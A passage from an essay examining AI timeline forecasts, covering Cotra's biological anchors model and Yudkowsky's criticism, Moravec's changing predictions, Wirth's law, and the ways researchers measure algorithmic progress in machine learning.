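| Brain-sized network, medium wait | 10³³ | $10 quadrillion | 30% |
| Brain-sized network, long wait | 10³⁶ | $10 quintillion | 15% |
| Genome | 10³³ | $10 quadrillion | 10% |
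| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | $10²⁴ | 10% |

Nobody could afford most of these costs, so the forecast depends on how fast they fall. Cotra assumed that the price of computation halves every 2.5 years and that better algorithms halve the amount needed every two to three years. She also expected somebody to spend $1 billion on a single training run by 2025, and the largest budget to double every two years after that, up to 1% of national GDP. Since spending does not grow at a constant rate in this model and each anchor is a wide range of values, she calculated the probabilities year by year in a spreadsheet. They came to 10% by 2031, 50% by about 2050 and almost 80% by 2100.

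### A worked example

To isolate the effect of the guess about algorithmic progress, suppose spending stays fixed and AI requires 10⁸ times as much computation as developers can afford today, a gap of 26.6 doublings. If only hardware improves, at 0.4 doublings a year, closing the gap takes 66 years. The table shows how long it takes if algorithms improve too.

| Algorithms halve the computation needed every | Total doublings per year | Years to close the gap |
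|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.40 | 66 |
| 3 years | 0.73 | 36 |
| 2.5 years | 0.80 | 33 |
| 2 years | 0.90 | 30 |
| 16 months | 1.15 | 23 |
| 8 months | 1.90 | 14 |

The hardware forecast is identical in every row, yet the wait ranges from fourteen years to sixty-six.

An error in the size of the gap moves the date less than an error in the growth rate, which changes the time taken by every one of the 26.6 doublings. At 0.8 doublings a year, a tenfold error in the computation required moves the date by about four years. A forecaster who kept that growth rate would have to cut the requirement by a factor of about 40,000 to shorten the forecast from 33 years to 14.

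### Did the adjustable numbers produce the thirty years?

When Yudkowsky's character learns that Cotra's model has a parameter for algorithmic progress, he replies that he had been wondering which "tunable underdetermined parameters" let the model produce a forecast of thirty years so exactly. His criticism seems fair in the worked example, where Cotra's range of two to three years for this parameter gives a wait of 30 to 36 years, and her midpoint gives 33.

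However, the available evidence limited her choice of numbers. Alexander quotes her reasoning in his second review of the report, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, from February 2026. Cotra wrote that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of the model. Her chief source was a 2020 study by Hernandez and Brown, in which the computation needed to match an old image classifier halved about every 16 months. They also reported a halving time of 13 months for software that solves a standard set of optimization problems. A colleague who knew an older study by Grace thought that study was consistent with any halving time from 13 to 36 months.

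Cotra chose a slower rate of algorithmic progress than Hernandez and Brown had found, because they had studied narrow problems with clear benchmarks that large groups of researchers could work on directly. Nobody could yet measure progress towards an AI that transforms the world, and she thought such an AI might also need separate advances in vision, language and motor control. She admitted there was "massive room for judgment" and expected many readers to change her numbers.

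In the worked example, halving times of 13 to 36 months give waits of 20 to 36 years. So the evidence Cotra had in 2020 could support a wait of thirty years, but not fourteen. Her adjustment of the 16-month figure, which she explained, added about ten years. This gives some support to Yudkowsky's charge, but it is far from showing that she chose the rate to get the date she wanted.

The anchors gave Cotra much more freedom. They run from 10²⁴ to 10⁴¹ FLOP, a range of 56 doublings, or seventy years at 0.8 doublings a year. Alexander argues in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* that this hardly matters, because the highest and lowest anchors cancel out, and a forecaster who keeps only the most plausible one gets nearly the same date. That is true for the weights Cotra picked, but other weights would give another date. In the worked example, changing from a medium to a long wait for feedback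 moves the date by about twelve years.

*Contra Alexander's half defence of bio anchors*, a reply to that review, goes further and treats the cancelling as a bad sign in itself. It imagines an economist who forecasts growth of 2.5%, with a low end that depends on the Second Coming and a high end that depends on visiting aliens. The two ends may balance, but a prime minister would still wonder how the economist had arrived at the middle. The reply concedes that the comparison is unfair to Cotra. The comparison does counter the idea that averaging makes an estimate safe, because averaging removes random errors but leaves any error that all the anchors share.

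Alexander's earlier experiment with the spreadsheet also doesn't show that the date would hold if only one input changed. The median moved only from 2052 to about 2065, but he had changed several inputs in opposite directions, and their effects roughly offset each other. He assumed faster algorithmic progress, with the compute required halving every eighteen months. But he also slowed the fall in hardware prices to a halving every 3.5 years, cut the largest budget from 1% of GDP to 0.1%, and lowered the expected growth of the economy.

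Cotra's own revision is better evidence that the inputs could have been different. In 2022 she moved her forecast to 2040, and she explained that the change came mostly from thinking more and talking to people, and less from events in the world. If so, she could in principle have forecast 2040 in 2020 using the same model. That forecast would have been twenty years out, so it would not have fit Platt's law.

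### Would the same method have given 2050 in any year?

The arithmetic supports this defence, which Yudkowsky gave to his imaginary Open Philanthropy, up to a point.

The worked example starts in 2020, assumes 0.8 doublings a year, and puts the arrival of AI in 2053. In 1990 the gap was 24 doublings wider. Those doublings take thirty years at that rate, so a forecaster using the formula in 1990 would also have said 2053. The forecast horizon would have been 63 years in 1990 and 33 in 2020. Forecasts made this way would match Platt's law only around 2023, when the horizon is thirty years.

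This only works if the forecaster in 1990 starts from the same requirement, and the people who made such forecasts did not. Moravec thought 10¹³ operations per second would be enough, and left out training. A later calculation with Cotra's requirement can show that the trends were steady between 1990 and 2020, but not that anybody in 1990 would have thought of that requirement, or that it is right.

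David Schneider-Joseph found a subtler problem, which Alexander reported in *Open Thread 422*. Cotra estimated how far machine learning fell short of the brain partly by comparing other technologies with their natural counterparts, such as dialysis machines, which are less efficient than kidneys, and solar panels, which are more efficient than leaves. Most of these comparisons have little to do with the state of machine learning in 2020, so someone who made them in 2000 or 2040 would have got much the same answer and applied it to the algorithms of that year.

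Such a forecaster ignores the algorithmic progress that has already happened. In the worked example, suppose that people estimate the same requirement "with today's methods" every year. In 2000 the gap is 8 doublings wider than in 2020, because hardware has had twenty fewer years to improve, and they predict 2043. In 2020 they predict 2053, and in 2040 they predict 2063. The date slips by six months each year. In general it slips by *a*/(*h* + *a*) of a year each year, so the faster algorithms improve, the faster the date slips. If better algorithms halve the computation needed every eight months, the date recedes by nearly ten months a year, which is not far from Platt's law.

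On this explanation, forecasters can keep predicting human-level AI in about thirty years without choosing a comfortable number, because their way of measuring current algorithms gives the same result in every decade. It is unclear how far this explanation applies to Cotra, because she also used scaling trends from real machine-learning systems, and those would have looked different in 2000. Alexander asked whether everyone had missed the point.

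### Which inputs were wrong?

By 2026 people could compare several years of actual growth with the rates Cotra had assumed. Much of that comparison had already been made for an update of a related model. Tom Davidson had built on her report in 2023, as he explains in *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff*, by adding the possibility that AI speeds up AI research. His growth rates therefore rise as AI does more of the research. According to Alexander, this addition moved the median forecast from 2053 to 2043.

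In *Takeoff speeds update crunch time* (2025), John Crox then replaced Davidson's assumptions with figures from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks spending, chips and algorithms. Alexander used that update in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* and found that Cotra and Davidson had been close on how much companies would spend and how quickly computation would get cheaper, but had left out the growing length of training runs. Their large mistake was to put algorithmic progress at 30% a year, when Epoch puts it at 200%.

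| What grows | Expected growth per year | Epoch's figure |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic efficiency | 1.3 times | 3.0 times |
| Physical computation | 2.8 times (implied) | 3.6 times |
| Effective compute | 3.6 times | 10.7 times |

With a threefold yearly gain, the computation needed halves every seven or eight months, close to the last row of the worked example. On Alexander's figures, algorithms account for about three quarters of the missing doublings. He thinks Cotra went wrong because the study she relied on measured progress on an easy task, while progress at the frontier has been much faster. Even if she had used the published 16-month halving time without adjusting it, her estimate of progress would have been far too low, because that halving time is a gain of only about 68% a year.

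Crox's update makes the hardware forecasts look less accurate. He puts growth in effective compute at about 12 times a year, compared with about 2.5 times in Davidson's original model. He also reports that physical training compute was growing four to five times a year, which is faster than the model's growth in effective compute. So Davidson's model, at least, badly underestimated physical computation too, even if the guesses about prices and budgets looked good separately.

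Crox's account doesn't quite support Alexander's claims that Davidson's model gives AGI in 2030 with Epoch's numbers, and that correcting algorithmic progress alone would have brought Cotra's forecast very close. Crox starts from a date of 2040 for full automation of the economy, and Epoch's growth rates for hardware and algorithms together bring it forward only to late 2034. He also cuts the computation required from 10³⁶ to 2 × 10³² FLOP, a factor of 5,000. He gets the lower figure by estimating that the systems of 2024 could automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks, and working up from there to the computation needed to automate everything.

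The lower requirement alone would move the date to 2032, and both changes together move it to late 2028. Crox's headline date of about 2030 averages faster and slower scenarios. He concedes that the 2.5% is hard to ground in data. So roughly half of the improvement comes from measured growth rates, and the other half from a new guess about the quantity that Moravec, Kurzweil and Cotra tried to estimate from the brain.

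Calling 2030 the corrected answer is also questionable, because human-level AI has not arrived and Alexander is comparing Cotra's forecast with what forecasters now believe. His comparison is reasonable evidence that her growth rates were too low, since Epoch's figures don't depend on anyone's opinion about AGI, but it is weak evidence about the date. Forecasters in 2026 may be favouring a few years because it sounds respectable, just as people in 2020 may have favoured a few decades.

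Cotra could have built more uncertainty into her model, which gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as the ones forecasters now favour. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, later complained that the model was overconfident because it treated the halving times for prices and algorithms as fixed numbers. If Cotra had given them wide ranges, a standard check of which inputs mattered most would probably have identified algorithmic progress. The blogger Nostalgebraist noticed that the algorithmic forecast rested on one paper about image classifiers, but he mentioned it almost in passing because he was mainly criticising the model's reliance on Moore's law.

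Yudkowsky had also expected new methods to make any such extrapolation useless. Alexander thinks the one large surprise since 2020, that models improve when they use more computation while answering, was too small to explain the error. *Contra Alexander's half defence of bio anchors* disputes this and points out that GPT-5 used at most about ten times the training compute of GPT-4, whereas each earlier generation had used about a hundred times more than the one before. A formula that counts only training compute would miss that kind of progress.

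AI Futures still uses the older formula, but no longer bases the requirement for human-level AI on the brain. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* calls the older forecasts surprisingly good compared with what other people of the time would probably have said. That is a lenient test, since one forecaster named 2010. The group thinks there is now better evidence about the requirement. It uses measurements by METR, a research organisation that tests how long a coding task AI can complete, measured by the time a skilled person would need. The forecasters extrapolate this trend against effective compute until it reaches the task length at which they guess an AI could replace a company's programmers.

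## Why did AI not arrive when the predicted hardware did?

The first hardware date in Moravec's forecast was 2010. By Yudkowsky's account, supercomputers reached Moravec's figure of 10 trillion operations per second in 2008, but human-level AI did not arrive with them.

Supercomputers probably reached 10 trillion operations per second even sooner. In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), a short history of his own forecasts, Moravec wrote that several had passed that speed by the early 2000s. Virginia Tech had just linked 1,100 Macintosh computers for about $6 million and measured their combined speed at over 10 trillion operations per second. Moravec had expected such a machine to cost $10 million and to arrive shortly before 2010.

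So the hardware forecast was right, though slightly cautious. Whether the AI forecast failed depends on what Moravec said would happen once the hardware existed.

### What did Moravec predict?

Several readers objected to the date of 2010 that Yudkowsky's dialogue gives for Moravec's forecast of strong AI.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, called this reading of Moravec uncharitable and most likely wrong. He thought it came from the sentence about the $10 million supercomputer. He took the surrounding text to mean that Moravec expected AI to transform the world between 2010 and 2030, with broad error bars. The pseudonymous writer Gwern pointed out that Moravec later said only that cheap hardware of this power would be available in the 2020s. On Gwern's reading, research can only really start once the hardware exists, and Moravec never committed to how long it would then take.

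Carl Shulman, who writes about AI forecasting, defended the emphasis on hardware. He argued that forecasters should consider computing power, research labour and time, but focus most on computing power, which has grown by many orders of magnitude while research labour has grown by only a few.

Yudkowsky replied that Gwern's evidence came from 1998. By then Moravec had seen ten more years pass and may have been updating an argument that was starting to look wrong.

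Evidence from 1988 mostly settles this in Moravec's favour. Kirkus Reviews (1988) quoted the prediction at the opening of Moravec's *Mind Children* (1988) that "robots with human intelligence will be common within fifty years", or by 2038. A description of the book also includes the forecast that one of Yudkowsky's readers cited, of human equivalence within forty years, or by 2028. Moravec was therefore forecasting human-level ability as well as the hardware, but for about the time when a $1,000 computer would match the brain.

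Yudkowsky's claim about Moravec's method is better supported. Moravec wrote in the book that a thousandfold error in his estimate of the brain would move the arrival of "fully intelligent machines" by only twenty years, so he must have expected intelligence to follow the hardware fairly closely.

His forecasts changed a good deal over the years:

| Forecast made | Operations per second needed | Machine | Hardware expected | Human-level ability expected |
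|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 10¹² | Apollo-scale project costing a few billion dollars | About 1984 | No separate date |
| Late 1970s | 10¹² | Supercomputer | About 2000 | No separate date |
| 1988 | 10¹³ | $10 million supercomputer | Before 2010 | No separate date |
| 1988 | 10¹³ | $1,000 computer | By 2030 | 2028, and common by 2038 |
| 1998 | 10¹⁴ | $1,000 computer | 2020s | About 2048 |

The 2048 date comes from *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), which compares computers to a flood slowly covering a landscape of human skills. Moravec expected the flood to cover the highest peaks within another half century. He had also said fifty years in 1988, and in *Rise of the Robots* (1999) he wrote that robot brains would start rivalling human intelligence by 2050. This looks a lot like a receding date, although he was describing slightly different things each time and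 his horizon was closer to fifty years than thirty.

It also changes the comparison by AI Futures, in which Moravec moved his date from 2010 to 2040 in eleven years, because the 2010 date was for hardware and the 2040 date was for ability. In 1988 his date for human equivalence was 2028, so that prediction moved twelve years in eleven, almost exactly as Platt's law implies.

By 2000 Moravec had also begun to predict that ability would lag behind hardware. He still expected a $1,000 computer to match the brain by about 2030, but in *Robots* he predicted that robots would by then be only about as competent as larger mammals. Two more generations of robots would have to follow, one thinking like small primates and one like people. So Yudkowsky was partly right that Moravec adjusted his argument over time. But the 1988 forecast of ability can't be judged until 2028 at the earliest, so the supercomputers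 of the 2000s could not have refuted it.

### Why wait for a cheap computer?

If computing power is what matters, the first AI should appear on the first computer that is fast enough, whatever it costs. Moravec answered in 1998 that nobody would use a $20 million machine to imitate one person when millions of real people were available for much less. He said scientists needed those machines for physical simulations, and AI would have to wait until about $1,000 would buy the computing power of a brain.

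He had not always thought so. In the 1970s he hoped that somebody would pay for a crash programme, and in the essay *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* he suggested that human equivalence might come "perhaps by the next decade". Between 1974 and 1998 his estimate of the computing power required rose a hundredfold, or fewer than seven doublings. The budget he thought realistic fell from a few billion dollars to $1,000, or more than twenty halvings. So most of the extra wait came from his lower expectations of spending rather than his higher estimate of the computing power required.

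The history of AI research gave him some reason for pessimism. He measured computing power in MIPS, or millions of instructions per second, and calculated that it grew 100,000-fold between 1960 and 1990, while the power available to a typical AI program stayed at about 1 MIPS. In the early 1960s AI researchers had some of the largest computers in the world. By the mid-1980s they had $10,000 workstations that were hardly faster. His later essay *Robots, After All* explains that falling prices gave researchers more machines instead of faster ones until about 1990, when everyone had a computer. After that, the power available to each program doubled every year and reached 500 MIPS by 1998. Programs began to read text, recognize speech and steer cars across the country, and he wrote that work long dismissed as barren was suddenly producing results.

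The economist Robin Hanson questioned this explanation in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998). He asked why, if progress depends on how fast the typical researcher's computer is, the field should not fire nearly all its researchers and give the rest supercomputers.

Moravec answered with a small model. It starts with 1,000 researchers, each with a 100 MIPS workstation, and assumes that human-level AI needs 100 million MIPS. It also assumes that the price of computing halves every year while the total budget for computers stays fixed.

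| Researchers | Computing power each, in workstations | Hardware is sufficient in year |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 20 |
| 500 | 2 | 19 |
| 125 | 8 | 17 |
| 10 | 100 | 14 |

Firing 99% of the researchers brings the hardware forward by only six years, and the remaining ten must then make all the discoveries the thousand would have made. Moravec thought they couldn't, because many discoveries depend on luck and "luck depends on having enough lottery tickets". Hanson replied that the model needed a formula for how the number of successful experiments depends on both researchers and computers. If extra workers were always equally useful, the best plan would be to stop all research until the hardware became cheap enough, then hire millions of people.

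In a reply to Hanson that bears on the 2010 date, Moravec conceded that other bottlenecks would appear if somebody gave a few researchers 100 trillion operations per second overnight. He then thought a human brain had that much computing power. So by 1998 at the latest, he did not believe that one computer as fast as the brain would be enough.

### Running a mind and training one

Moravec's hardware date did not include the time needed for training. A computer running at 10¹³ operations per second matches his estimate of the brain's speed, so it needs about thirty years to do as much computation as a person's brain does in thirty years. Virginia Tech's cluster would have finished training in the mid-2030s, and only if it learned as efficiently as a child. At Cotra's middle estimate of 10³³ operations, training would have taken the cluster about three trillion years.

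Moravec saw part of this problem. In the 1998 paper he imagined factories where supercomputers, perhaps a thousand times as powerful as a robot's own computer, would do the learning once and copy the results into every robot. If the robot's computer ran at his figure of 10¹⁴ operations per second, such a supercomputer would perform about 3 × 10²⁴ operations in a year, three times Cotra's estimate for a human lifetime. But he had predicted a date only for the robot's computer, and at the rate given in his 1988 book, a thousandfold increase takes another twenty years.

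That could account for much of the delay after 2008, but it assumes that someone in 2008 knew what to train and had the data to train it on.

### Did researchers lack methods or data?

Moravec's adviser John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, thought existing computers were fast enough. He believed the field needed theoretical breakthroughs, and joked that they would take two Newtons and three Einsteins. Moravec thought this attitude had held the field back because it gave generations of students a reason not to ask for faster machines.

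Hanson noted that the successes Moravec cited were in chess, vision, speech and handwriting, which many researchers had avoided because they knew those problems needed a lot of computation. These researchers had chosen problems where they thought programs were limited mainly by a lack of knowledge. If they were right, faster computers would not have helped them much. Moravec agreed that intelligence would need terabytes of accumulated knowledge as well as computing power, but he still thought computing power determined how fast AI advanced.

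The arrival of deep learning around 2012 is a good test of these explanations. Deep learning means training neural networks with many layers. In 2012 AlexNet, one such network, won a major image-recognition contest by a wide margin. Its designers had trained it for about a week on two video-game graphics cards, using more than a million labelled photographs.

Price explains why this happened in 2012 better than raw computing power does. The two cards together were slower than Virginia Tech's cluster, so someone could have done the same computation eight years earlier for $6 million. But a graduate student could buy graphics cards and try many ideas that failed, which nobody could do on a shared supercomputer. Gwern adds that deep learning did not take off as soon as computing became cheap enough, around 2010.

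The data mattered too, since the collection of photographs did not exist in 2004. The core of the method dated from the 1980s, although AlexNet also used newer techniques that made large networks easier to train. This fits Moravec's remark about seeds quite well, because an old idea that had seemed disappointing began to work once people could run it at scale. It fits McCarthy's view less well, at least for recognizing images, because no new theory of intelligence came first.

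Moravec did not know which approach would succeed. In his replies to the 1998 commentaries, he said that more specialized designs seemed much superior to neural networks for robots. He could be right about the price of computing and the need for learning and still favour a different approach from the one that succeeded. Anyone who adds a fixed delay to a hardware date for "finding the methods" has the same difficulty, because the delay depends on which of many ideas works and who happens to be trying it.

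After 2012, developers stopped waiting for cheap computers. *on ai and compute*, a post about an analysis by OpenAI, reports that the computation used in the largest AI projects had been doubling every three and a half months. AlphaZero, a game-playing program that appeared about five years after AlexNet, used tens of thousands of times as much computation as AlexNet did. Moore's law would have given roughly a tenfold increase in that time, so most of the growth must have come from larger budgets and longer training. Moravec's claim that nobody would spend a fortune on AI was right while the methods looked doubtful, but developers began spending heavily once the methods worked.

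### Faster chips and slower programs

Hardware progress can seem to disappear in ordinary computing too. The computer scientist Niklaus Wirth complained in 1995 that software was getting slower more rapidly than hardware was getting faster. This is called Wirth's law, though he credited the observation to his colleague Martin Reiser. Wirth thought programmers could write slower software because hardware kept improving and customers could not tell essential features from merely pleasant ones.

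In *Spending Moore's Dividend* (2008), James Larus of Microsoft examined how software had used the gains in computer speed. Over about a decade, the speed of personal computers on standard tests rose 52-fold. The hardware specifications Microsoft recommended for running Windows grew at about the same rate as Moore's law, while the number of lines of code in Windows grew much more slowly. So programs came to need far more hardware resources per line of code.

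One of his examples is the part of Windows that sends documents to a printer. Its design had changed little since 1995, so one might expect it to run fifty times faster on a modern machine. According to the later journal version of *Spending Moore's Dividend*, a Microsoft developer found that security and other additions had slowed it by a factor of 1.5 to 4, and more capable printer drivers by another factor of 2. The data for a page had also grown from 1 megabyte to 96, because printers had added colour and higher resolution.

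Larus also blames programming habits. Modern languages hide the details of the machine, which makes large programs easier to write but often slower to run. In one of his experiments, displaying "Hello World" in a pop-up window took about 21 times as much computation as printing it in a plain text window. When a program runs acceptably, developers have little reason to tune it, even if tuning would halve the resources it needs.

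He offers these as hypotheses, since nobody had measured how much each one contributed. His evidence supports the claim that software used up much of the improvement in hardware, which is weaker than Wirth's law. Users also got a lot in return, including colour printing, better security and spelling checks while they type.

Wirth and Larus were writing about software that did a known job inefficiently. A word processor from 1990 would have run very fast on a computer from 2008. But no AI program from 1990 would have become as intelligent as a person on that computer, because nobody yet had the methods to write a program that intelligent. The delay in AI therefore had a different cause, which more efficient programming would not have fixed.

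Platt's law is about the dates that forecasters choose, so it is separate from both of these problems and has nothing to do with how fast software runs. People could mix them up because Larus opens his report with an old joke about the heads of Intel and Microsoft, "Grove giveth and Gates taketh away", and Alexander's heading about Moore's law and Platt's law has the same form.

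## How is algorithmic progress measured?

To measure algorithmic progress, researchers have to estimate how much computation an old method would need to do what a new one does. Neither the 30% yearly gain that Cotra and Davidson assumed for algorithms nor Epoch's later figure of 200% is a direct measurement.

### Effective compute

Suppose an old method needs 10²⁵ FLOP of training to reach a certain test score, and a new method needs only 10²⁴ FLOP. The new method is ten times as efficient, so a developer who uses 10²⁴ FLOP with it has 10²⁵ FLOP of effective compute.

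*Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) compares the models of 2012 with those of 2018 by imagining the older models scaled up until they match the newer ones, using more computation, parameters and data and some tuning, "but nothing more clever than that". The efficiency gain is the computation this scaling would take, divided by the computation the 2018 models took. Physical compute in the largest AI experiments had grown 300,000-fold over those six years. Hernandez and Brown multiplied this by an efficiency gain of 25 and concluded that effective compute had grown 7.5 million-fold. They called this calculation more speculative than the rest of their paper, partly because the 25 came from image recognition, while many of the largest experiments were on games and language.

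*From AGI to ASI* (2026) does a similar calculation for recent years, multiplying annual gains of 1.5 times from cheaper hardware, 2.5 times from larger budgets and 3 times from better algorithms. It rounds the result down to a tenfold gain in effective compute each year. Researchers have to infer the threefold gain from algorithms because nobody scales up old models to see how much computation they would need to match newer ones.

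*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares the usual way of measuring algorithmic progress to the way economists measure productivity. Economists work out how much growth extra workers and machines can explain, and call the rest productivity. AI researchers likewise work out how much of the improvement in models extra computation can explain, and call the rest algorithmic progress. If they underestimate what computation contributes, they overestimate algorithmic progress. The rest also includes any other improvements, such as better training data.

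### Old programs on new machines

Grace compared gains from algorithms with gains from hardware in a 2013 survey of six fields: logic puzzles known as SAT problems, game playing, factoring large numbers, physics simulation, operations research and machine learning. As Hernandez and Brown report, she found that gains from algorithms had been roughly 50% to 100% as large as those from hardware, and had mostly come in small steps. If gains are counted in doublings and hardware doubles in power every two years, the efficiency of algorithms doubled every two to four years. This is one way to read her result, and Cotra's colleague thought the result allowed for faster progress.

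Her estimates required a lot of judgment. For chess and Go, she estimated how much a doubling of computer power improves a program's rating, and credited software with all the improvement that Moore's law could not explain. She advised readers to treat the results as optimistic, because people are more likely to notice and measure the problems on which progress is fast. Sherry and Thompson supported this suspicion in 2021, when they examined more than a hundred families of algorithms. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) reports that about half of these had improved little or not at all.

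A cleaner method is to run old and new programs on old and new machines. Fichte, Hecher and Szeider did this in 2020 for SAT problems, where the task is to find out whether any combination of true and false values satisfies a logical formula. They ran programs from 2019 on hardware from 1999, and programs from the early 2000s on hardware from 2019. The two combinations solved a similar number of problems, so about twenty years of better algorithms had improved performance roughly as much as twenty years of better hardware.

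Koch and colleagues published a similar comparison for linear programming in 2022. A linear program finds the best plan under a set of limits, such as the cheapest mix of ingredients that meets a nutritional standard. A mixed-integer program also requires some of the answers to be whole numbers, which usually makes the problem much harder. Between about 2001 and 2020, hardware became 20 times faster. Better algorithms made solving linear programs another 9 times faster and mixed-integer programs about 50 times faster, for total speedups of 180 and 1,000 times. Over those nineteen years, the algorithmic gains averaged only 12% and 23% a year.

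This method keeps the problem and the machine the same, so little else can explain a difference in speed. But it can only measure a speed-up on problems that the old program can finish. Koch and colleagues found that the most important progress was on problems that old programs could not solve. In a recent benchmark, 62% of the problems had gone from needing more than 24 hours to taking 104 seconds on average.

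The choice of problems matters too. Hernandez and Brown cite an older test by Robert Bixby on 1,892 mixed-integer problems, in which programs doubled in speed every 13 months for 21 years. That is a gain of about 90% a year, far above the 23% that Koch and colleagues found for the same type of problem. The periods overlap only partly, and Bixby ran the company that sold one of the programs, so he had a reason to want fast progress.

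This kind of test is harder to do on AI. Researchers can install and run an old SAT program, but they would have to retrain an old neural network at a modern scale, which could cost millions of dollars and still not match a modern network's score.

### Matching AlexNet

Hernandez and Brown avoided most of that expense by choosing an old, easy target, the accuracy of AlexNet, which won the contest in 2012. AlexNet included the right label among its five best guesses for 79.1% of the test pictures. They trained newer networks until each matched that accuracy. They calculated the operations this took by multiplying the operations per picture by the number of pictures in the data and the number of passes through them.

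By 2019 the network EfficientNet-b0 needed 1/44 of AlexNet's training compute. It made 1/22 as many passes through the pictures, and each pass took half as many operations. This reduction is equivalent to halving the compute needed every 16 months, the rate Cotra started from. Moore's law would have made hardware about 11 times more efficient over the same period.

Measuring training in operations rather than dollars excludes the effect of better or cheaper hardware. Entrants in the DawnBench contest cut the cost of training another image classifier from $2,323 to $12.60 in less than a year, but part of that 184-fold reduction came from cheaper cloud computing and fuller use of the chips, neither of which is an improvement in the method.

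The result depends on small decisions about training. Many of the newer networks reached AlexNet's score exactly when a preset schedule changed how quickly they learned. Hernandez and Brown smoothed the schedule, which often raised the measured efficiency two- to fourfold. AlexNet had reached 78.8% accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the training data. If its designers had stopped there, the measured gain would have been 30-fold instead of 44-fold.

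A bigger problem is the choice of target score. The harder the target, the faster progress looks, because an old network can reach an easy target with a little more computation but may need an enormous amount to reach a hard one, or never reach it at all. Erdil and Besiroglu calculated that the measured pace could vary about tenfold for this reason. Hernandez and Brown found a halving time of 17 months for a harder target of 92.9%, which is reassuring, but networks in 2019 could easily reach both targets.

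Progress was faster on other tasks. For machine translation, the computation required fell 61-fold in three years, halving every six months. For Go, it fell eightfold in about a year, though that was one research group improving its own program.

This method also leaves out the progress needed to reach a score for the first time. AlexNet was a large advance over earlier systems, but the measurement starts from it. Hernandez and Brown thought that an earlier game-playing program might easily have needed a thousand times more computation to play Go as well as DeepMind's AlphaGo, so they believed 44 might be a serious underestimate. Cotra adjusted the same result in the opposite direction. Both adjustments are reasonable, and the AlexNet measurement cannot show which should be larger.

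### Fitting a curve with a term for time

Erdil and Besiroglu collected published results for image-recognition networks instead of using a fixed target, and fitted an equation in which accuracy depends on computation, the amount of data and the year. If two networks used the same computation and data but the later one did better, they attributed the difference to better methods. Their fit implied that the computation required for a given accuracy halved every nine months. The 95% confidence interval was 4 to 25 months, so the yearly gain could be anything from 1.4-fold to eightfold. Almost all of the gain came from using computation more efficiently, and they detected no gain from using data more efficiently.

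Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, applied the idea to text. They started from a scaling law, a formula for how a language model's errors fall as the model and its training data grow, and added time to it. In simplified form:

*L* = *A* / (*N* · *g*ᵗ)ᵅ + *B* / (*D* · *h*ᵗ)ᵝ

Here *L* measures how badly the model predicts the next word, *N* is its number of parameters, *D* is the amount of training text and *t* is the number of years since the reference year. *A*, *B*, α and β are constants that describe how errors fall as *N* and *D* grow. The new terms are *g* and *h*. Every year, better methods multiply the value of each parameter by *g* and the value of each word of text by *h*. If *g* is 1.5, a network with a million parameters does as well as one with 1.5 million did the year before.

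Training compute is about 6 × *N* × *D*, so with *N* and *D* unchanged, effective compute grows by a factor of *g* × *h* each year. Ho and colleagues fitted their equation to 231 models from 2012 to 2023, tested on two old collections of text. They tried about 90 versions of the equation to find the one that best predicted held-back results. The compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is about a 2.7-fold gain a year, which people usually round to threefold, equivalent to Epoch's figure of a 200% yearly increase.

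Such a fit uses models at the sizes people built, and it doesn't depend on any single score. Its main difficulty is that training compute rose almost every year, so the data contain few cases, such as large old models, that would separate the effect of compute from the effect of time.

The equation also assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any date. Parker Whitfill argued that this could make the estimate much too high or too low. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a 2026 review of these estimates, reports that if he is right, the true growth rate might be up to nine times slower. The review's author, who worked on the 2024 study, calls his argument "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal". Updated data have also widened the interval, which now runs from 1.5-fold to 64-fold a year.

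In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) estimated efficiency separately for each developer. They used 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025, with scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. They found that some developers used computation up to 61 times as efficiently as others. Even among models by the same developer, those near the top of the efficiency range were 41 times as efficient as those near the bottom, after allowing for release date.

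The assumption of equal methods is wrong. But the improvement that developers shared was 7.5-fold between early 2023 and late 2024, or about 3.5-fold a year, close to the older estimate. On a mathematics test, it was 11-fold, or about 4.4-fold a year. These figures leave out lasting advantages that a developer kept to itself, so total progress at the best companies may have been faster.

### Joining many benchmarks

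Language models now improve so quickly that most benchmarks are useful for only a year or two. Early models all score close to zero and later ones all score close to 100%, so no single test can follow progress for long. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, joined 38 benchmarks into one scale, using 1,324 scores from 179 models. They gave each model a capability and each benchmark a difficulty and a slope, and chose the values that best fit this equation:

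*score* = σ(*slope* × (*capability* − *difficulty*))

The function σ is an S-shaped curve from 0% to 100%. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. Two models that have never taken the same test can still be compared, as long as other models' scores connect the tests they took.

The second step is to separate computation from better methods, with *F* for training compute:

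*capability* = *k* × log(*F*) + *b*

The number *k* measures how much capability rises with computation when the methods stay the same, and *b* measures the quality of the methods. To estimate *k*, Ho and colleagues needed families of models of different sizes that one developer had trained in the same way. They had enough data for only three families, each with four models, all from Meta's Llama series. The average *k* was 0.168. Among the most capable models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year, so the computation needed for a given capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year.

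Those twelve Llama models greatly affect the answer. The first two families give yearly gains of fivefold and fourfold, but the third, Llama 3.1, gives twentyfold. Its *k* is lower, so extra computation explains less of the improvement and better methods must explain more. Ho and colleagues distrusted the Llama 3.1 result but had no strong reason to exclude it. Across all three families, the range is from no gain to fiftyfold.

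They also tracked the models that used the best methods of their time, whether or not these were the most capable, and estimated ninefold progress a year, with a range of 3 to 40. Both calculations assume that a better method saves the same share of computation in small training runs as in large ones, which may well be false.

### How quickly can others catch up?

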